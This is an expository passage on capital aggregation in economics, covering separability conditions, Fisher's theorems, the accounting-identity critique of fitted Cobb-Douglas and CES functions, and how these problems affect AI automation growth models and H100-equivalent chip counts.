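The interest rate causes problems when statisticians add machines up by value. They could instead give each kind of machine a fixed weight, such as one unit of capital for a robot and fifty for a factory, and add up the units. This total would serve as K if any two economies with the same total and the same workforce produced the same output, whatever their mix of machines. Between the 1940s and the 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which this is true and found that they almost never hold exactly.

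### Separability

Suppose output depends on two kinds of machine and on labour, F(K₁, K₂, L). A modeller wants to replace the two stocks with one total, J, which depends only on K₁ and K₂, so that F(K₁, K₂, L) = G(J(K₁, K₂), L). Wassily Leontief and the Japanese economist Masazo Sono independently found the condition for this in the 1940s. It is

∂(F₁/F₂)/∂L = 0,

where F₁ and F₂ are the marginal products of the two kinds of machine. The ratio F₁/F₂ is the number of machines of the second kind that can replace one of the first kind without loss of output. The condition, called separability, is that this number must not depend on how much labour the economy has. If only the total J affects output, a swap of machines that leaves J unchanged must also leave output unchanged, whether there are ten workers or ten thousand.

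Vans and conveyor belts can't be added into one stock, because the rate at which a firm would trade one for the other depends on how many workers it has. A van needs a driver, unlike a conveyor belt, so a firm with plenty of workers might give up two belts for a van, while a firm short of workers would not give up even one. The same is true of robots that work alone and tools that people use, so a model that contains both has to keep them in two separate stocks.

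### Fisher's theorem

In 1965, Franklin Fisher of MIT asked what separability requires of an economy with many firms. In his model, each firm has machines that no other firm can use, workers move to wherever they add the most output, and all firms make the same good. Fisher (1981), in *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates*, restates his best-known result, which assumes constant returns to scale and one kind of capital in each firm. A capital total exists if and only if every firm's production function has the form

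f(K, L) = F(bK, L),

where F is the same for all firms and b is a fixed number for each firm. The total is then the sum of every firm's machines multiplied by its b.

The theorem allows some firms to be more productive than others, though firms with Cobb-Douglas functions must have the same exponents. If two such firms have a capital exponent of 1/3, and one gets twice as much output from the same inputs, each of its machines counts as eight of the other's, because 8 raised to the power 1/3 is 2.

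Workers move between firms until their marginal product is the same everywhere, and that marginal product is the wage. With constant returns, what remains of a machine's output after wages is the machine's marginal product, which is what it earns. Fixed weights are correct only if the ratio between any two machines' earnings is the same at every wage. But a wage rise reduces a machine's earnings by a larger percentage when its firm employs more workers per dollar the machine earns. So the ratio stays fixed only if, at each wage, all firms employ the same number of workers per dollar their machines earn. With constant returns, this is true only of firms that are identical apart from b.

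A small example shows how the weights move. A bakery and a bread factory make the same bread. The bakery's output is K^(1/3) L^(2/3), where K is its number of ovens, and the factory's is K^(1/2) L^(1/2), where K is its number of production lines. If the wage w is measured in units of output, the marginal products are

- one more oven: 4/(27w²)
- one more production line: 1/(4w).

An oven therefore adds 16/(27w) times as much output as a production line. This ratio is about 0.59 at a wage of 1 and about 1.19 at a wage of 0.5. It rises as the wage falls because the bakery uses more labour per machine and so gains more when labour is cheap. No fixed weights are right at both wages, so any automation that changes wages also changes the correct weights.

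Automation also breaks the condition more directly. Suppose a third firm bakes with robots alone, and each robot adds 0.25 units of output a year whatever the wage. A robot is then worth half a production line at a wage of 0.5, one line at a wage of 1, and two lines at a wage of 2. Automated and ordinary firms always differ by more than a multiplier on capital, so an economy partway through automation cannot meet Fisher's condition. The wage stops affecting the weights only when no firm employs anyone.

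Samuelson's surrogate production function depends on a version of the same requirement, since it works only if both industries use capital and labour in the same proportions. Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, points out that equal proportions satisfy a more general condition found by the economist W. M. Gorman. When Gorman's condition fails, the capital total changes with relative prices, and Brown thinks predictions based on that total deserve little confidence.

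### Several kinds of capital

Fisher considered firms with both plant and equipment, and asked when an economy can have a total for all capital, a total for equipment alone, or both. A total for equipment requires that, at a given wage, the earnings of a piece of equipment do not depend on how much plant the firm has. If even one firm has a Cobb-Douglas production function of plant, equipment and labour, the economy cannot have a separate total for plant or for equipment, whatever the other firms are like. It can still have a total for all capital if the other firms are suitable.

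The conditions are stricter for an economy to have both a total for all capital and a separate total for equipment. With constant returns, every firm must be able to replace a unit of plant with a fixed amount of equipment. Fisher remarked that an economy with both totals would satisfy "a macro-economist's production fantasies".

The theorem assumes that machines cannot move between firms, and Fisher (1981), in *Aggregate Production Functions*, asked whether this immobility causes the aggregation problem. Mobility does help with machines of one kind. If any firm can hire any lorry, lorries can be added up by counting them, and the same applies to standard computing capacity that any firm can rent. Mobility does not help in adding lorries to looms, because separability still has to hold between them. Baqaee and Farhi conclude that, apart from exceptional cases, factors cannot be aggregated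 if they are immobile or imperfect substitutes.

### Labour and output

A production function also contains totals for labour and output. Fisher (1969), in *The Existence of Aggregate Production Functions*, found that these totals are also problematic when capital is tied to particular firms. With constant returns, a labour total exists only if all firms hire the different kinds of worker in the same proportions at any given set of wages, and an output total exists only if all firms produce the same mix of goods at any given set of prices. For example, a hospital and a shipyard would have to employ surgeons and welders in the same ratio and produce the same mix of operations and ships.

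Charles Blackorby and William Schworm extended the analysis in the 1980s by describing all the economies that have a capital total. They then studied when totals for inputs and outputs can exist in the same production function. Requiring each additional total can only reduce the number of economies that qualify. Felipe and Fisher's 2003 survey concluded that no real economy is likely to meet the conditions.

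Hours of labour can be added together correctly only if an hour of skilled work is a perfect substitute for a fixed number of unskilled hours. Otherwise the weights on skilled and unskilled hours change with relative wages, as the weights for ovens and production lines do. Baqaee and Farhi think the participants in the Cambridge controversy concentrated on capital partly because labour seems easier to add up, since hours are a natural unit, and partly because workers can change jobs while machines can't be moved to other uses in the short run.

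AI could change relative wages substantially. Under the wage changes in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, a wage-weighted labour total would give an hour of cognitive work about a third less weight, relative to an hour of other work, than it would without AI.

### How far an exact total is from a typical economy

Baqaee and Farhi restate the separability condition in terms of substitution. A group of factors can be added into one total only if every factor outside the group substitutes equally easily for each factor inside it. If capital includes lorries and looms, for example, σ between labour and lorries must equal σ between labour and looms, and must stay equal however much of each factor the economy has. Fisher's theorem is a special case, in which σ between labour and a firm's capital is the same for every firm.

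They then prove that this property generically fails, meaning that an economy that has it loses it after almost any slight change, such as a small shift in one producer's elasticity or the addition of a producer with a tiny share of sales. The theorem applies to any group of distinct factors, including groups called "labour" or "land".

An approximate total always exists for very small changes. In a competitive economy, a small percentage increase in a factor raises output by that percentage times the factor's share of income, so 1% more of a factor that receives 5% of income raises output by 0.05%. A total that weights each machine by its share of income is therefore approximately right for small changes, but less accurate for larger ones because the shares themselves change. If the bakery has 100 ovens and the factory has 100 production lines, ovens receive 37% of capital income at a wage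 of 1 and 54% at a wage of 0.5.

Some parts of an economy have exact totals. Baqaee and Farhi define an island as a group of producers that sells a single product to the rest of the economy and uses inputs that nobody outside the group uses. One production function can then replace the whole island without error. Suppose railways use track, signals and locomotives only to create train capacity, and then combine that capacity with drivers. Only the amount of capacity affects the rest of the economy, so capacity is an exact total for the three kinds of equipment. If outsiders also use an input, such as electricity, the modeller can treat the part delivered to the island as a separate good. The island still has its own production function, but its total does not include the economy's whole supply of electricity.

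Modellers can test a proposed capital total by asking whether the machines in it work together to make one thing, and whether anything outside the group affects the rate at which one machine can replace another. A total for the equipment in one industry may pass. A single K for every machine in the economy would pass only if all the machines jointly produced a uniform "capital service" that was then combined with labour.

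### Smooth functions from rigid firms

Fisher's theorem concerns production functions that hold for any combination of machines and labour. In 1955, the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that firms can together have a well-behaved production function even when their individual production functions look nothing like it, provided the firms differ from one another in the right way.

Each plant in his model has a fixed capacity and needs fixed amounts of two inputs, such as labour and fuel, for each unit of output. No plant can replace labour with fuel, so each plant's σ is 0. A plant runs if the price of its output covers the cost of both inputs, and otherwise shuts down. When wages rise, the plants that need the most labour shut down, so the economy uses less labour relative to fuel, and its σ can be 1 even though no plant has changed its method.

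To get exactly 1, Houthakker needed plants to follow a form of Pareto distribution. If a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of labour and fuel that a plant needs per unit of output, the capacity at each combination must be proportional to a₁^(α₁−1) · a₂^(α₂−1). Total output is then a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and fuel, with exponents α₁/(α₁ + α₂ + 1) for labour and α₂/(α₁ + α₂ + 1) for fuel. If α₁ and α₂ are both 1, capacity is spread evenly over all combinations, labour and fuel each receive a third of income, and the plants' owners receive the rest as profit.

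Houthakker's function has no term for total capital. It accounts for machines through the distribution of plants, and Baqaee and Farhi can fit his model into theirs only by treating each plant's capacity as a separate factor. New machines therefore change the function itself rather than moving the economy along it.

Whether the function stays Cobb-Douglas depends on what the new machines do. If automation halves the labour needed in every plant, the distribution keeps its shape and the exponents stay the same. If investors in the evenly spread case instead add plants that need fuel but no labour, until these make half of all output, labour's share falls from a third to a sixth. If wages then double while the price of fuel stays the same, output from the older plants halves, and labour's share falls further, to a ninth. The function is therefore no longer Cobb-Douglas, because under Cobb-Douglas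 a change in wages would not affect labour's share.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They describe work as an ordered series of necessary steps. AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person checking only the final result. For example, AI might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report. Once a firm has chosen its chains, it needs fixed proportions of labour for checking AI and labour for manual steps.

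In the model, firms choose their chains and job descriptions before they know how effectively they will use AI. Once they find out, the less effective ones do not produce. If checking labour becomes cheaper, some of these firms do produce, and they need more checking per unit of output than the firms already producing. The economy therefore substitutes between the two kinds of labour although no individual firm does. Demirer and colleagues show that total output can then follow a CES function with σ below 1.

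Like Houthakker's result, this one requires a particular distribution of firms. If σ is 0.5, the formula requires a firm's output to be proportional to one divided by the square root of its effectiveness with AI, so a firm a quarter as effective as the best firm would have to produce twice as much. There is no obvious reason for real firms to follow this pattern.

The weights in the CES function also depend on how firms organise work, which in the model changes suddenly when AI quality passes certain thresholds. In one example with two steps, firms use no AI while its quality is below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, use it for the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chain both steps above that. Each reorganisation changes the weights because it changes how much of each kind of labour a unit of output needs. A modeller who keeps the weights fixed as AI improves is therefore assuming that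 firms do not reorganise, contrary to the paper's main prediction.

Demirer and colleagues also acknowledge that their CES function holds only along a single path of input combinations, because all the firms in their model need the same amount of manual labour per unit of output and the capital stock is fixed. A function that held for any combination of the three inputs would require firms to differ in at least two of their input requirements. Capital's place in the formula is also assumed rather than derived. The paper gives a possible foundation for substitution between two kinds of labour, but none for adding up machines.

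Both models change the meaning of σ, which now describes how firms differ from one another and can't be found by studying any single firm. If AI makes firms more alike, or gives some of them methods that others can't use, σ can change even if no firm's ability to replace a worker at a given task has changed.

### Approximate totals and large changes

Solow never expected an exact total, and one that is off by 1% would be good enough for most purposes. Fisher (1969), in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions*, examined whether accepting an approximate total makes the conditions much easier to meet. He found that a good approximation requires separability to hold approximately, unless the production functions become increasingly irregular as the approximation improves. A total that is reliable over a wide range of inputs therefore requires firms that are nearly alike.

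Over a narrow range it needs much less, as the bakery and the factory show. The example starts with 100 ovens, 100 production lines and about 54.6 workers, which gives a wage of 1 and output of 94.4. At this point, the correct weights count an oven as 0.59 of a production line. The table keeps these weights and the workforce fixed while the capital total grows, with the new machines either all ovens or all production lines. For comparison, the last column gives the forecast of a modeller who fits one Cobb-Douglas function to the initial income shares.

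| Capital total | Output if all new machines are ovens | Output if all are production lines | Cobb-Douglas forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial level | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| 10% higher | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| 10 times higher | 206 | 292 | 249 |
| 100 times higher | 435 | 931 | 658 |

For a 10% increase in capital, the modeller's error is about 0.1%, which is too small to notice. For a hundredfold increase, the same capital total and the same workforce can produce either 435 or 931 units, depending on which machines make up the total. The Cobb-Douglas forecast is wrong by hundreds of units in either case, though it correctly predicts that output rises much less than capital does, because both kinds of machine have diminishing returns.

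The aggregate can also stay accurate through long periods of ordinary growth. Suppose workers in both firms become 2% more productive every year, and wages also rise by 2% a year. A unit of effective labour then costs the same as before, so the relative earnings of ovens and production lines do not change, and the old weights remain correct. K causes the least trouble in economies like this, where wages keep pace with workers' productivity and labour's share is steady, which is roughly the pattern Kaldor described. Fisher found something similar in his 1971 simulations, where an aggregate function predicted wages well as long as labour's share was roughly constant. During rapid automation, labour's share would not be constant.

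The errors can be more than trivial even in ordinary times. Baqaee and Farhi revisited a well-known account that attributes much of the rise in skilled workers' pay relative to other workers' in the United States to cheaper equipment. Replacing its single production function with a model of many connected industries reduced the contribution of cheaper equipment by 20%. They offered the exercise mainly as a demonstration, but the change it studies is far smaller than full automation.

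Brown preferred to justify totals using prices instead. John Hicks had shown that, whatever the technology, goods can be treated as one if their prices always rise and fall in proportion. Researchers can check this from price data without knowing the production functions. The condition is unlikely to hold when AI advances quickly, since in many forecasts computing power and robots become far cheaper relative to buildings and land.

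The high interest rates that come with very rapid growth would change the relative earnings of different kinds of capital even if purchase prices stayed fixed. In a competitive economy, a dollar of capital has to earn the interest rate plus its yearly depreciation. Suppose buildings lose 2% of their value a year and software loses 33%. At 4% interest, a dollar of buildings must add 6 cents of output a year and a dollar of software 37 cents. At 30% interest, they must add 32 cents and 63 cents. The weight of buildings relative to software would roughly triple, from 0.16 to 0.51.

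## Why aggregate functions fit the data even where none exists

Economists have fitted aggregate production functions to economic data since 1928 and have often found an excellent match, even though totals with no exact meaning ought to predict poorly. The exponents even tend to be close to the shares of income that go to labour and capital. Paul Douglas, who fitted the first Cobb-Douglas function with the mathematician Charles Cobb, wrote in 1976 that this agreement supported the competitive theory of wages and "disproves the Marxian". *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) still cites good fit, including "satisfactory empirical performance" among its reasons for choosing Cobb-Douglas.

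Critics from Henry Phelps Brown in 1957 to Felipe and McCombie today argue that the figures in these regressions fit together by definition, because they all come from the same set of accounts.

### From bookkeeping to Cobb-Douglas

Value added is what firms have left from their sales after paying for materials. All of it goes to somebody, either as wages or as profits, so

Y = wL + rK,

where w is the average wage and r is total profits divided by the value of capital. This is the accounting identity. It holds in every economy, whatever the technology, because statisticians calculate r by dividing the income that is not wages by K.

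Let α be capital's share of income, rK/Y, so that labour's share is 1 − α. In growth rates, the identity becomes

growth of Y = [(1 − α) × growth of w + α × growth of r] + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L.

Now suppose that α stays constant for some decades, and that the sum in square brackets is steady at λ a year. Adding up the growth over t years gives

Y = B·e^(λt)·K^α·L^(1−α),

where B depends only on the starting year. This is a Cobb-Douglas function with constant returns to scale, technical progress of λ a year, and exponents equal to the factor shares. The derivation uses no assumption about technology, competition or the way firms choose their methods.

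For example, suppose capital's share is 0.35, the workforce grows by 1% a year, capital by 3% and wages by 2%, and the profit rate is constant. Output then grows by 3%. To find total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the part of output growth that inputs do not account for, an economist subtracts 0.35 × 3% for capital and 0.65 × 1% for labour, which leaves 1.3%. This equals labour's share times wage growth, 0.65 × 2%. With data from one set of accounts, measured TFP growth always equals the growth of wages and the profit rate, weighted by the shares of labour and capital.

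Two different economies could produce these accounts. In one, technology is Cobb-Douglas, with a capital exponent of 0.35 and progress of 1.3% a year. In the other, firms cannot substitute machines for people because every machine needs a fixed crew. Each year's new machines let a worker produce 2% more but cost 2% more per worker, and firms set prices so that wages take 65% of value added. Nobody could tell the two economies apart with any regression on Y, K and L. But if the capital stock doubled overnight, output would rise by 27% in the first economy and not at all in the second, where the extra machines would have no crews.

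The same thing happens when researchers compare firms in a single year. If all firms pay about the same wage and earn about the same profit rate, the identity makes output per worker a linear function of capital per worker, and a Cobb-Douglas curve can fit that line very closely. *The Aggregate Production Function* (Felipe and McCombie, 2025) cites a calculation by Herbert Simon in which the error stays below 15% even when capital per worker varies twenty-five-fold. It also recounts that Samuelson, as a student, fitted a plain sum of labour and capital to Douglas's data and got a correlation of 0.97, the same as Douglas had found with his curve.

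### Changing shares and the CES function

A Cobb-Douglas function fits less well when factor shares drift, so economists often use a CES function instead. Solow and three colleagues introduced it in 1961 after finding that output per worker rose less than in proportion to wages. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, as the percentage rise in output per worker for each 1% rise in wages.

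Output per worker, however, is by definition the wage divided by labour's share. If labour's share is constant, the estimate of σ must be 1. If wages double while labour's share rises from 60% to 65%, output per worker rises by a factor of 1.85 and the estimate is about 0.88. On the usual interpretation, labour's share rose because firms found workers hard to replace. Stronger unions, or tougher competition that cut profit margins, could have produced the same figures.

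Felipe and McCombie reach the CES function from the identity by a purely mathematical route. They start from

Y^ρ = b₁(wL)^ρ + b₂(rK)^ρ.

When ρ and both weights are 1, this formula is the accounting identity. As ρ approaches 0, with weights equal to the factor shares, it becomes a Cobb-Douglas function. Other values of ρ give a CES function, with the wage and the profit rate replacing the usual efficiency terms for labour and capital. With suitable weights, every version matches the accounts in a base year and stays close to them for values near that year's, so a researcher can choose the ρ that best fits the drift in factor shares.

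If this is right, the estimated growth of labour's and capital's efficiency should match the growth of wages and profit rates. Felipe and McCombie point to a 1988 study of Australian manufacturing that used an even more flexible function. The study estimated that labour's efficiency grew by 3.78% a year, while real wages grew by 3.76%. Its estimate for capital's efficiency was 0.78% a year, the same as the growth of the profit rate.

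### Solow and the Humbug economy

The critique became well known through an attack on Solow's 1957 study of American growth, which established the standard way of measuring TFP. Solow used data on the US private non-farm economy from 1909 to 1949. For each year, he took the growth of output per worker, subtracted capital's share times the growth of capital per worker, and called the remainder technical change. He then removed the accumulated technical change from output per worker and fitted curves to the result. A Cobb-Douglas function with a capital exponent of 0.353 fitted almost perfectly.

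The exponent on capital in Solow's fit had to be close to 0.35. Once he had removed technical change, the remaining series grew each year by capital's share times the growth of capital per worker, and capital's share was close to 0.35 throughout. The economist Warren Hogan pointed this out in 1958, and Solow replied that "not all tautology is bad".

Shaikh (1974), in *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra*, made the point with invented data. He kept the American figures for capital's share but chose output and capital per worker so that the points on a graph spelled the word HUMBUG. In the first four years, which form part of the H, capital per worker stays at 2.00 while output per worker goes from 0.80 to 0.70, 0.60 and back to 0.70. Solow's method attributes all of this movement to technology, and removing it leaves output per worker at 0.80 in all four years. Across the full data set,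 a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.34, the average capital share, accounts for more than 99% of the variation in output per worker after this adjustment.

In a one-page reply, Solow said that he had never meant his procedure as a test. He then applied his own standard, a good fit without using factor shares, to the Humbug data. With a steady time trend to represent technology, the regression explained about 0.5% of the variation. If real data usually gave that result, he wrote, nobody would be discussing production functions.

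He did not report the same regression for his own data. Felipe and McCombie do, and they find a capital exponent of −0.081, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression explains 97% of the variation, but nearly all of that comes from the time trend.

In *Laws of production and laws of algebra* (1980), an expanded version of his article, Shaikh answered that economic theory does not require technology to improve at a steady rate. With a more complicated function of time, even the Humbug data fit reasonably well. His function has 16 parameters for 38 data points, so the fit is not impressive in itself. But it shows how much the fit depends on the technology term, because a researcher who can choose the path of technology after seeing the data can make almost any production function fit.

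Good fits are also less common than Douglas believed. Shaikh (2005), in *Nonlinear Dynamics and Pseudo-Production Functions*, fitted Cobb-Douglas functions with a steady time trend to American data for 1948 to 2000, and to data from a simulated economy in which firms use fixed proportions and capital has no marginal product. In one version, the capital exponent for the United States was 0.395, about twice capital's actual share of 0.19. For the simulated economy, it was 0.019, compared with a share of 0.16. Shaikh then showed how to adjust the technology term until a function that had failed appeared to work perfectly.

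In 1987 Solow offered a different defence, arguing that the algebra cannot prove aggregate functions spurious because it would apply equally to a factory with one physical product and physically measured inputs, where a production function certainly exists. Felipe and McCombie respond that a regression on physical quantities alone could fail, because the accounting identity connects those quantities only through prices. Solow is right that an economy with a true Cobb-Douglas function would also satisfy the identity. But this does not answer the critics' main point, which is that a good fit is not evidence for such a function if the data would fit equally well without one.

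### Testing the critique on simulated economies

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true technology and can compare it with the estimate. Fisher ran the first large experiment of this kind in 1971, and Shaikh's 1980 chapter describes it in detail. Fisher used the set-up of his own theorem, giving each industry a separate Cobb-Douglas function, but deliberately violated the conditions for aggregating capital. In 1,010 runs of 20 years each, an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function still predicted wages well whenever labour's share happened to be roughly constant.

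Fisher concluded that the Cobb-Douglas function fit because labour's share was steady. Economists had generally thought that the share was steady because the economy had a Cobb-Douglas function, but Fisher wrote that "causation runs the other way". Shaikh used the accounting identity to work out which version of the function would fit best in each kind of run. The best version should include a time trend when only technology improved and omit it when only the stock of machines changed, which is what Fisher had found. Fisher later accepted the accounting explanation, and in endorsing Felipe and McCombie's *The Aggregate Production Function and the Measurement of Technical Change* (2013) he called the apparent fit to money values a tautology.

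Felipe and McCombie describe a starker example with ten firms. In each firm's physical production function, labour has an exponent of 0.25 and machines have an exponent of 0.75. Firms set prices a third above their wage costs, which gives labour 75% of value added. A regression on money values then gives exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, the reverse of the true values, with a nearly perfect fit. When they replaced the physical quantities with random numbers, the regression on money values gave the same exponents.

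The example works because its assumptions about prices make the values of output and capital fixed multiples of the wage bill, so the regression data contain no information about the true technology. Real firms differ in their wages, profit margins and profit rates. In a 2024 follow-up with Mehta, Felipe and McCombie reached a milder result. Estimates from money values were wrong about the technology and did not exactly match factor shares, but they were likely to be closer to the shares. In simulations without any physical production function, the estimates approached the shares when wages and profit rates varied little between firms.

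The same suspicion applies to other regressions on money totals from one set of accounts. Shaikh himself later found a high correlation between the sales of American industries and the labour needed to make their products, and took it as strong evidence for the labour theory of value. Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug Labor Values*, argues that this correlation also results from rearranging accounting identities.

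### An artificial economy with AI capital

In 2026, researchers at the University of Alcalá in Spain extended these experiments to AI. They first modelled an economy of several industries, each of which can choose among techniques that combine ordinary equipment, intangible assets such as software and data, and AI in different proportions. At each profit rate, every industry uses its cheapest technique. They then built a second model in which individual firms change technique slowly and at a cost, banks allocate credit, and innovation speeds up as AI improves. This model produces yearly totals for output, capital and labour, and the researchers fitted Cobb-Douglas functions to these totals as if they were official statistics.

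The fit was nearly perfect, but the estimates could be economically impossible. In some cases the capital exponent was above 1 and the labour exponent was below 0, which would mean that hiring more people reduces output. The estimates also changed sharply between periods, while the fit stayed close. A close fit is easy to get when all the series rise together. The ten-firm example is more worrying in practice because its wrong answers look reasonable, whereas an applied economist who found a negative exponent for labour would probably discard the regression.

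In the first model, the researchers found reverse capital deepening in nearly all their randomly generated economies under the baseline settings. They could construct examples of reswitching, but it did not usually appear in the random economies. These economies are simulated, and how often an anomaly appears depends on how the modeller draws the techniques. Reverse capital deepening was rare in the actual input–output tables that Han and Schefold studied. The Alcalá results therefore show what could happen in an economy with varied capital, but are weak evidence about how often it does.

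The study's most original idea is "capital precipitation," in which AI assets suddenly lose their market value but remain usable. For example, if somebody releases a free model nearly as good as a company's valuable one, the company's model may become worthless as an investment although it can still do the same work. Ordinary depreciation is gradual, and much of it reflects wear or obsolescence. Here the economy can still produce as much as before, or even more because more people can use the technology.

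In the simulations, abundant AI capacity pushes prices down, so the money value of output per worker can fall while physical output per worker rises. Statisticians could correct for this if their price indices fully captured the fall in prices, which is difficult for services that change as quickly as AI. Otherwise, a production function fitted to money values would show productivity falling even though the technology had raised it.

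### Does the critique require constant shares?

The growth economist Jonathan Temple published a partial defence of aggregate production functions in 2006. He thought the accounting critique had some force and that more researchers should know about it, but that it rested on restrictive assumptions, above all constant factor shares. He also argued that simple growth models can be instructive as parables, and that much statistical work on growth does not require an aggregate production function.

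*On the Motion of the Planets and Temple's "Aggregate Production Functions and Growth Economics"* (Felipe and McCombie, 2009) denies that the critique needs constant shares. The identity holds whether or not the shares change, and a more flexible function can follow them when they do. The paper also rejects the view that studying smaller units solves the problem. An industry's accounts obey the same identity as a nation's, so smaller units help only if researchers have data on physical quantities. Felipe and McCombie compare growth theory to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements well for centuries even though it was wrong about which bodies orbited which.

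The two sides were partly answering different questions. Temple was right that stable shares matter for whether the simple Cobb-Douglas function fits, since it worked in Fisher's simulations when the shares were steady. Felipe and McCombie were right that a good fit from a more flexible function does not reveal the technology either. Temple himself identified the underlying difficulty, which is that researchers need a separate measure of technology to estimate a production function, but usually estimate the function because they lack one.

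Felipe and McCombie go too far in suggesting that no study based on money values can reveal anything about technology. The accounting identity requires wages and profits to add up to value added, but it does not determine how firms react when wages change. Suppose a town raises its minimum wage and its restaurants then install more ordering machines than restaurants elsewhere. Their accounts would balance whether or not they installed the machines, so the increase in machines is evidence about substitution.

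Few economists have taken up the dispute. In their 2024 paper, Felipe and McCombie attribute this to Solow's importance in the field and say that students of growth theory no longer hear about any of the three critiques.

### Which numbers in AI models are exposed

An AI growth model draws on many kinds of evidence, and the identity affects only some of them.

| Input to the model | Usual source | Exposure to the accounting critique |
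|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | What remains of output growth after subtracting weighted inputs | High |
| Capital exponent, α | Capital's share of income | High |
| σ for a whole economy | A CES function fitted to national totals | High |
| σ for individual plants | Plants' reactions to differences in wages | Lower, if the wage differences have an outside cause |
| Computing speed, energy use, robot output | Physical counts and engineering tests | None |

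Capital's share of income is the portion paid to the owners of capital. It measures how much output would rise with more capital only if capital earns its marginal product, which the modeller has to assume. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) makes this assumption for an AI sector with its own Cobb-Douglas function, using capital's share of income in the information and communication industries of the United States, the European Union and China as the exponent. Its stock of AI capital, about $0.95 trillion in 2020, is the total of past corporate investment less 10% depreciation a year. The investment data cover financial transactions involving private AI companies, so the stock measures money spent rather than the number of machines.

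Some new estimates of σ are open to the same criticism. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, add AI as a separate type of capital to an economy-wide CES function and find that it complements the combination of skilled workers and equipment. *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI* fits a two-level CES function to 67 countries for 2022 to 2025 and finds that generative AI raised the productivity of most workers. Either finding may be correct, but a close fit to national totals would not confirm it, because changes in bargaining power or profit margins could affect the same figures. Estimates of how quickly research runs into diminishing returns have a similar weakness when they measure new ideas by national TFP.

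Estimates from individual plants are safer mainly because researchers can more easily find out why wages differed. A plant in a town with high wages may employ more skilled people, in which case researchers can learn little about substitution from its accounts. The estimates are more reliable if wages differ because of a local law or a large new employer, and more reliable still if researchers count the machines instead of adding up their prices.

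Physical measurements avoid the problem altogether. Engineers who design an oil refinery know how much crude oil it needs for a given output of fuel without consulting national accounts. Economists have estimated few production functions from such data, mostly for narrow processes such as ploughing, woodworking and moving oil. Economic models of AI automation use more of this evidence than most growth models do. The number of operations a chip performs per second is a physical measurement, as is the number of operations used to calculate the cost of a digital worker in Erdil and Besiroglu's model and in *GATE*. Estimates of how much computation a human job requires are very uncertain, but not because of an accounting identity.

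### What happens when shares stop being stable

In Solow's data, capital's share stayed between 31% and 40% for four decades, and this stability produced his close fit. In models of AI automation, that stability ends. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, capital's share rises from 40% to 55%. Ten times as much capital gives 2.5 times the output with a Cobb-Douglas exponent of 0.40, and 3.5 times with an exponent of 0.55. A modeller who used 0.40 because it had fitted the past would be assuming a stable capital share, which the scenario does not have.

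A CES function allows the shares to change, but a σ estimated from national totals describes how they moved while wages and capital per worker rose together for decades. The two economies with identical accounts had the same history, yet they responded completely differently when capital doubled and the workforce did not. Automation forecasts are about cases where capital grows much faster than the workforce, so a close fit to the past gives little assurance about them. The fit gives no reason to expect slow growth either, since the same accounts are compatible with machines that replace people easily once the technology changes.

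TFP would also become a poor guide to progress. In a fully automated AK economy with a fixed output per unit of capital, output and capital grow at the same rate, and capital receives all the income. The standard calculation therefore subtracts the full growth rate of capital from that of output, and would give zero TFP growth even though the economy could be growing by 30% a year, ten times as fast as today.

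## Whether computing power can be counted as one factor

Computing hardware seems to have the physical unit that Joan Robinson said capital lacked. Engineers can count how many arithmetic operations any AI chip performs per second, and the count does not change with prices or the interest rate. Both *GATE* and Erdil and Besiroglu's model rely on this count.

A common physical unit is not enough to justify adding different machines together, however. Engineers can rate lorries and speedboats in horsepower, but a haulage firm cannot replace a thousand horsepower of lorries with a thousand horsepower of speedboats. For machines of different generations, Fisher's condition requires a new machine to equal the same number of old ones in every use. The new machine must also need that many times as much of every other input, including electricity, as one old machine does.

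### Epoch AI's chip-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the largest designers have sold and converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

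Epoch AI calls the count an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications, not measured performance. The count also includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and chips that owners have retired.

### Comparing three chips

The table compares the H100 with two later Nvidia chips. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. Interconnect speed is how fast it can exchange data with neighbouring chips. The memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and the rest from Nvidia's specifications.

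| | H100 | H200 | B200 | B200 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 2.27 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 141 | 180 | 2.25 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 | 2.39 |
| Interconnect (GB per second) | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 2.00 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 700 | 700 | 1,000 | 1.43 |

Apart from its power use, the B200 comes fairly close to meeting Fisher's condition, since every specification that determines its speed is 2 to 2.4 times that of the H100. The H200 does not meet the condition, because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 1.8 times the memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth. Epoch AI's count gives the H100 and H200 the same weight.

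Whether the extra memory matters depends on the work. In training, a chip usually uses each number it fetches from memory in many operations, so arithmetic tends to limit its speed. When a trained model writes an answer, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each token. Engineers use a roofline model, which Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends, to find out whether arithmetic or memory is the bottleneck.

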